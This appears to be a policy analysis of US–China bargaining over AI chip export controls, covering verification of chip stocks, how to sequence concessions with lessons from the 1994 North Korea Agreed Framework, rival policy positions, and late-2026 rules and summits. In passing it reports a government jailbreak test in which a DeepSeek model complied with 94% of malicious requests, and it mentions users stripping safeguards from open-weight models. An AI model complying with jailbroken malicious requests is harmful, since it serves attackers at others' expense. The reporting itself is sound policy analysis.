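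An early count of the rival's chips would also be of some use if the deal collapsed. The supplier would know roughly how many the rival had at the time of the count, and would have to estimate only what it had added since.

The supplier could build some checks into the chips it exports. Scher and Thiergart discuss a design in which a secure processor beside each AI chip records samples of the chip's memory or controls which other chips it can exchange data with. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A chip could also prove its approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers, and a government that had left the deal would have a strong reason to try. These checks also wouldn't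 cover chips from the rival's own factories unless the rival agreed to include them there too.

#### Matching payments to what they buy

The supplier can treat each early payment as if the deal might end soon afterwards. Suppose it can spend 0.5 on either a promise about future training, worth 1 if the deal survives and nothing if it doesn't, or a package of chip records and verification work, worth 0.6 whatever happens. If the supplier thinks the deal has a 40% chance of surviving, the promise has an expected value of only 0.4, so only the package is worth buying. The promise would be the better purchase only if the chance of survival were above 60%.

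This suggests that **the supplier should trade early concessions for things that keep their value if the deal later ends.** In return for continuing promises, it should offer continuing benefits, which it can stop when the rival stops complying. For instance, it could offer a large early shipment of chips in return for a full count of the rival's existing chips and a delay to a memory factory. It would then provide cloud access month by month for as long as the rival kept to its training limits.

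The rule eases the conflict between providing benefits early and providing them late, because early benefits no longer have to secure the rival's behaviour ten years later. But the rival can apply the same reasoning, and will be reluctant to reveal where its chips are, or to delay a factory, in return for benefits that the supplier can cancel. It will want something equally permanent, probably chips or tools. The safest deal for the supplier may therefore be a small one in which each side gives up only a little that it can't recover.

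### Fuel oil and reactors for North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 combined early and late payment in this way. North Korea froze its small reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon, stopped building two larger reactors, and let international inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, a group of countries led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and build two modern reactors, less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003.

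On paper, each side had something to lose until the end. The group could stop the ongoing oil deliveries at any time. The reactors were the larger benefit, and North Korea would receive their essential nuclear parts only after inspectors had settled how much plutonium it had made. North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

The group was slow to deliver. Republicans who disliked the agreement won control of Congress within weeks of its signing. Money for the oil was often late, and the group didn't pour the first concrete for the reactor buildings until August 2002. North Korea caused delays too. It objected at first to reactors of a South Korean design, and work stopped for a time after one of its submarines ran aground in South Korea in 1996 with commandos on board. It also never gave inspectors a full account of the plutonium it had produced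 earlier.

Delay weakens a back-loaded deal even if everyone still intends to keep it. Suppose the reactors were worth 10 to North Korea on delivery, and each year of waiting reduced their value by 10%. In 2002, reactors due in 2003 would have been worth 9. If North Korea expected them in 2008 instead, they were worth 5.3, and if it also thought there was an even chance that they would never come, 2.7. The promised reactors should have become a stronger incentive each year, as in Thomas and Worrall's model, but their delivery was repeatedly postponed.

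The oil may also have lost some of its influence. Volpe writes that Washington knew the North Korean regime's survival "briefly" depended on energy imports under the deal. A benefit that was vital in the hard years of the mid-1990s wasn't necessarily enough to prevent cheating later. Volpe also advises Washington to keep supplying what it has promised as long as such a deal lasts, so that the other side has no excuse to break it.

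The deal collapsed within months. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which it later denied. The group stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted its reactor.

The United States' gains by then fit the rule fairly well. North Korea had made no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and it couldn't undo that delay. The two larger reactors had decayed on their building sites and were never completed. The inspectors' cameras and seals became useless as soon as North Korea decided to remove them.

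The deal's most serious omission was that it did not require North Korea to send its used fuel rods abroad early on. North Korea had removed about 8,000 of them from its small reactor shortly before the deal, and they contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Under the agreement, specialists sealed the rods in containers, but the rods were to leave the country only at a later stage. They were still at Yongbyon when the deal collapsed, and North Korea then extracted the plutonium. Removing them in the first year would have given the United States a lasting gain, although North Korea would surely have demanded more in return, since the rods were its best protection against a broken promise.

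We can't tell from one case whether a different schedule would have saved the agreement. North Korea may have wanted a bomb whatever it received, and its enrichment programme began while the oil was still arriving. The new US administration also distrusted the deal before the evidence about enrichment emerged. The freeze was still worth having while it lasted, and the oil cost far less than the reactors would have.

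In an AI compute deal, the nearest equivalent to the fuel rods would be a large stock of advanced chips inside the rival's territory. The supplier would have delivered the chips in return for limits on training, and the rival could use them for a banned training run the day it left the deal. A supplier that doubts its rival will stay should therefore keep that stock small, or provide more of the computing power from data centres outside the rival's borders.

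## Choosing between an early offer, a conditional offer and tighter controls

The United States could offer China relief from US chip controls at the outset, offer relief in exchange for specific limits, or tighten the controls and offer nothing yet. Each option has serious advocates, and much of their disagreement is about how long American leverage will last and how Beijing would respond.

### Dropping the controls to win China's help

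Mallaby supported the chip controls when they began, but after visiting China in 2026 he wrote in the *New York Times* that they had failed, according to The Wire China. He also told McGuire that if the United States had accepted that both countries would get powerful AI, it might have recruited China to help control its spread. He thinks Washington had to choose in 2022 between keeping the technology from China and keeping it from terrorists and rogue states, because a country that Washington is trying to hold back has little reason to help it police everyone else. The deal that follows from this argument would end the chip controls in return for joint work against proliferation.

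Mallaby worries most about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and its developer can't switch it off. By contrast, when hackers in Mexico used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT in a large cyberattack, both companies cut off the hackers' access. Chinese laboratories publish many of the best open-weight models, so a ban on such models that left China out would achieve little.

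Mallaby also thinks the controls gain less time than their supporters hoped. A few years ago, the head of a leading American laboratory told him that slowing China for three or four years would be enough, because AI would by then be improving itself and the race would be over. Mallaby replies that putting AI to use takes a long time. A law firm, for example, has to get its clients' agreement and protect their data before it can rely on a model. If China is only three to six months behind and adopts AI faster, the American lead may matter little.

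McGuire answers that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than having a large lead, and that the Biden administration thought it could get that lead. The administration also doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith. McGuire says Chinese leaders see arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. Mallaby got a different impression from talking to academics and executives in Beijing and Hangzhou, who were debating how to keep AI models in line with human intentions. Those conversations are good evidence of concern among researchers, but weaker evidence about the officials who would negotiate a treaty.

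One of McGuire's examples suggests that Washington didn't have to choose. During the Cold War, American engineers developed locks that stopped anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States quietly cooperated with the Russians on these locks because neither side wanted a thief or a rogue officer to set off a bomb, and neither had to abandon the arms race first. In September 2026, the United States and China likewise agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents while the chip controls were in force. But exchanging warnings requires much less of Beijing than stopping Chinese companies from publishing their models, and Mallaby may be right that China would want something in return for stopping them.

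His trade is also risky whatever Beijing intends, because the United States would give up chips for good in return for a promise it might be unable to enforce after about 2031. Selling the chips in batches would reduce the risk, but then Washington would be making a conditional offer and keeping its controls.

### Locking in a long lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls instead. The company, which develops Claude, thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories if they act soon. It wants Washington to crack down on smuggling, close off overseas data centres, restrict the supply and repair of chipmaking machines, and deter distillation. If this works, China would not match a major advance that American companies released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

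Anthropic expects such a lead to help with safety. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A long lead would ease that pressure and give the United States more influence over Chinese practice. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government centre's test using a common *jailbreak*, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

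Anthropic competes with the labs it wants to restrict, so it would profit from the policy. But its reasoning fits the two-period bargain, where harsh controls were worth the losses they caused if they left the supplier's later strength above 0.5.

The supplier can't be sure in advance that tighter controls will work. Suppose they raise the supplier's later strength from 0.4 to 0.6 if they work, but lower it to 0.35 if they fail, because the rival speeds up its own programme. Over the two periods, the supplier would then get 1.2 if the controls work and 0.95 if they fail, compared with 1.1 from bargaining. It should tighten the controls only if it thinks they are more than 60% likely to work.

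So far, Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite the controls. McGuire replies that the controls hurt more each year, and that faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. But he concedes that distillation makes it harder for the lead to grow. As American models improve, Chinese laboratories get better answers to train on.

A long lead might also fail to make anyone more careful, because American companies would still compete with one another if China were two years behind. The lead would help Washington in negotiations only if Washington were willing to trade some of it away, because Beijing has no reason to sign an agreement if it expects the United States to hold China back regardless.

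### Selling a limited number of weaker chips

A middle course would allow limited sales. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, accept that the Trump administration wants to sell chips. They would match the quality of exports to the best chips that Chinese companies sell in large numbers, and cap the quantity so that the United States kept perhaps eight or nine times as much computing power as China. They estimate the current ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

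Either limit would be stricter than the January 2026 rules, which let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, that could mean 2 million chips. ChinaTalk estimates the total computing power available to China at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so 2 million of them would increase that total by about 70%.

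The peg and the cap give Beijing opposite incentives. Under the peg, better Chinese chips allow better imports. In April 2026 the H200 would have failed the test, because it had about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C. It could pass once Huawei sold large numbers of the Ascend 960. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had already warned about this kind of sliding scale after Washington lifted its ban on the H20. If the United States relaxes its controls whenever Chinese chips improve, supporting Huawei gets China both better domestic chips and better imports. Under the cap, the more computing power China produces, the less it can import. That might discourage domestic production if Beijing mainly wanted imports, but it wants to replace them.

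The cap also depends on a ratio that nobody can measure well. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Suppose China has 2.75 million H100-equivalents and the American stock stays the same. A cap of 8 to 1 would let China import about 340,000 H200s if the ratio today is 9 to 1, but about 1.4 million if it is 12 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge the difficulty, and suggest a cautious ratio if the greater danger is selling too many chips and a looser one if the greater danger is hurting American companies.

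On its own, this is a policy for selling chips, and it does not require China to accept any limits on AI. But a cap could help Washington decide how much to offer in an AI compute deal. Washington could then release each batch of chips only after China had admitted inspectors or accepted a limit on training.

### Keeping concessions inside a treaty

A common objection to early relief is that Washington should make concessions only as part of a treaty. Once China has the chips, Washington has less to offer for the limits it wants most, and Beijing learns that it can get relief without giving anything up. A treaty would make each side's deliveries depend on the other's. If the Senate ratified it, a later president might also find it harder to abandon. Supporters can point to the H200, which Washington agreed to sell without asking for any limits on AI.

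The usual objection is that a treaty would take too long. Scher and Thiergart expect most methods of checking compliance to need years of research, and China's engineers will keep working during negotiations. In the pricing example, a rival with five periods of work left and nothing spent would hold off in return for a share of 0.28. If the treaty takes two periods to negotiate and the rival keeps building, it will have three periods of work left and will have already paid for its programme. It would then want a share of 0.42, and the supplier would gain nothing by agreeing. China has already spent much of the cost, so the real loss from delay would be smaller than in this example.

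An interim agreement, like the one with Iran in 2013, could help with both problems. Washington could license some cloud access during the talks if China paused work on a memory-chip factory and let inspectors begin counting its chips. China would get some relief before the treaty, and Washington could end the access if the talks failed.

### What each position assumes

The table sets out what has to be true for each position to be right, and what evidence would count against it.

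| Position | Build time | China's reply | AI progress | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End controls in return for joint work | Short enough that the controls will soon matter little | China helps stop dangerous models from spreading | Gradual, so a lead of a few months matters little | China gets the chips, but its laboratories keep publishing dangerous models |
| Lock in a long lead | Longer than the decisive years for AI | China negotiates more seriously when it is behind | Very fast, with transformative systems by about 2028 | Chinese models stay within six months of American ones despite strict enforcement |
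| Peg quality and cap quantity | Long enough for American chips to keep finding buyers | China buys chips no better than its own | Driven mainly by total computing power | China refuses the chips, or new estimates keep changing the cap |
| Make concessions only in a treaty | Long enough to finish the talks | China negotiates without speeding up its chip programme | Slow enough for inspection methods to catch up | China starts making fast memory in volume while the talks continue |

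Mallaby and Anthropic could agree that China needs five years to make its own chips and still disagree about what to do, because the choice also depends on when AI becomes decisive. If that happens in 2028, leverage that lasts until 2031 is enough. If it happens in 2036, the United States would have to preserve its lead for about five years after China stopped needing its chips.

Progress in 2026 fits the faster assumption better. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This also weakens Mallaby's point about slow adoption, at least for software, though law firms and hospitals may still take years to adopt AI.

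### Talks and controls from September to December 2026

At a September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up the AI incident channel and to hold further talks on AI in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which describe the purpose of the talks as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". That wording doesn't commit either side to any limit on AI. The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

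On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those that train frontier models. The rule also requires a licence if a data centre starts providing this much computing power to Chinese companies after receiving its chips.

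The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). American companies can still receive chips in the five countries with new licence requirements, as long as someone files monthly reports. Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

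#### A concession that Washington can now sell

The rule gives Washington something new to trade. When McGuire spoke to Mallaby earlier in the year, a Chinese company could legally train its best model entirely on an American company's cloud, so Washington could hardly have asked Beijing for concessions in return for access. Now that large rentals need a licence, American officials could approve them in return for limits on training, and revoke approval after a breach.

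The rule's official aim so far is only to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Rhodium Group separates controls that aim to hold back China's chip industry from those that Washington uses to bargain with Beijing. American officials have blurred this distinction. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had lifted its ban on the H20 in return for rare earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. If Beijing can't tell which controls Washington would trade away, it will find it hard to judge what an offer is worth.

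China's commerce ministry said the new rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing could retaliate by resuming its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

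#### What Shenzhen settled

Besides their agreement on military decisions, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not discussed how to define it. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

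The meeting did not settle the chip dispute. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that AI competition would not affect the military agreement. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain the trade truce beyond January, but a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne suggested that they would decide its future at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

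Beijing may expect another reversal. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Chinese officials blame the latest controls on divisions inside the Trump administration, and so have reason to stay close to Trump. Trump made those divisions more visible when, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Chinese officials attribute the controls to infighting, they have more reason to wait for better terms.

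#### Early effects of the rule

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or end the service. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a December 5 news summary. The firm thinks Chinese laboratories may now train their models at home and run them abroad. If so, the rule could increase demand for Huawei's chips while making it harder for Chinese companies to meet that demand. The Blackwell ban that Congress was considering in early December would leave H200s and licensed cloud access as the main computing power the president could offer.

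The new rule restricts the overseas access that Anthropic complained about in May, so American policy has moved towards what the company wants. But the US government still allows H200 sales, which McGuire opposes.

### How the positions fit the earlier steps

The estimate of build time gives McGuire and Anthropic their best support, though about five years also leaves some time to negotiate a treaty.

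Comparing a deal now with a deal later supports Anthropic's position only if controls can preserve American strength without large losses. If they can't, the comparison favours a small early concession that China would still have reason to honour later.

The concessions needed to slow China's chip programme are a reason for a deal to leave most of that programme alone. Mallaby's trade and the peg-and-cap plan both do this. Under Mallaby's trade, China would help against dangerous models instead of slowing its chipmaking.

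China would probably take early relief and keep building, which supports the case for putting concessions inside a treaty. But Beijing has reasons to want some benefits early, and an interim agreement could provide them.

Mallaby's proposal is strongest on whether a deal would last, because joint work against dangerous models is one of the few benefits on offer that China might still want in 2032. A supplier could keep the controls, against his advice, and still reserve this joint work as the benefit that keeps China in the deal once it can make its own chips.

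### A decision table

The best choice depends on the build time and on whether a deal or new controls would slow the rival's chip programme. The table uses the three build-time scenarios for China.

| Build time | Would a deal or controls slow the programme? | Favoured choice | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (about two years) | Yes | **Early offer:** chips now, in return for a full chip count and a delay to memory production | China takes the chips, but work on the memory factory continues |
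| Short (about two years) | No | **Small conditional offer:** shared warnings, and limits that apply to both sides | One side hides a serious AI incident from the other |
| Medium (about five years) | Yes | **Early offer in instalments:** a payment for each further period of delay | China asks for more each time while its engineers keep making progress |
| Medium (about five years) | No | **Conditional offer:** cloud access in return for limits on AI training | Leading Chinese laboratories turn down the access and train at home |
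| Long (about ten years) | Yes | **Tighter controls:** fewer machines and repairs, with relief saved for a treaty | Allies stop enforcing the controls, or Chinese models stay a few months behind |
| Long (about ten years) | No | **Conditional offer:** existing controls stay until a treaty provides relief in stages | A Chinese company starts making fast memory in volume |

If the rival is two years from making its own chips, the supplier will soon have little to withhold, so it should seek terms that will stay valuable after that. The case for a large early offer is strongest here, but only if the rival will delay something important. Otherwise the supplier would make large concessions for a programme that finishes on time anyway.

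With ten years left before the rival can make its own chips, the supplier has less need to make a generous early offer. If restricting chipmaking machines and repairs slows the rival, the supplier can keep its advantage and ask for more in a treaty. If those restrictions don't slow the rival, tightening them would lose the supplier sales and invite retaliation without gaining any time.

When AI progress is fast, a medium build time can have the same effect as a long one. If the decisive advances come by 2028 and China still needs imported chips in 2031, self-sufficiency will come too late to help it when those advances happen. A supplier confident of this would have a stronger case for tighter controls. But if it also thought that an AI accident could harm both countries, it would have more reason to seek limits quickly, even if that required large concessions.

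China's current position best fits the medium rows. A deal is unlikely to slow production of the processors that Huawei and SMIC already make, so the favoured choice is to offer cloud access in return for limits on training. It is less certain whether a deal would slow memory production. Washington could make a separate offer in return for a delay in memory production, delivered in instalments that it could stop if China continued the work.

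The licence deadline in February 2027 gives Washington a chance to test this at little risk. It could offer a few Chinese laboratories licences for large amounts of computing power in American-run data centres, on condition that they declare their largest training runs and stay below an agreed limit. The operators could measure how much computing power each laboratory used there, but couldn't see what it did in China. If the laboratories or Beijing refused, Washington would have given up almost nothing and would know more about what China wants.
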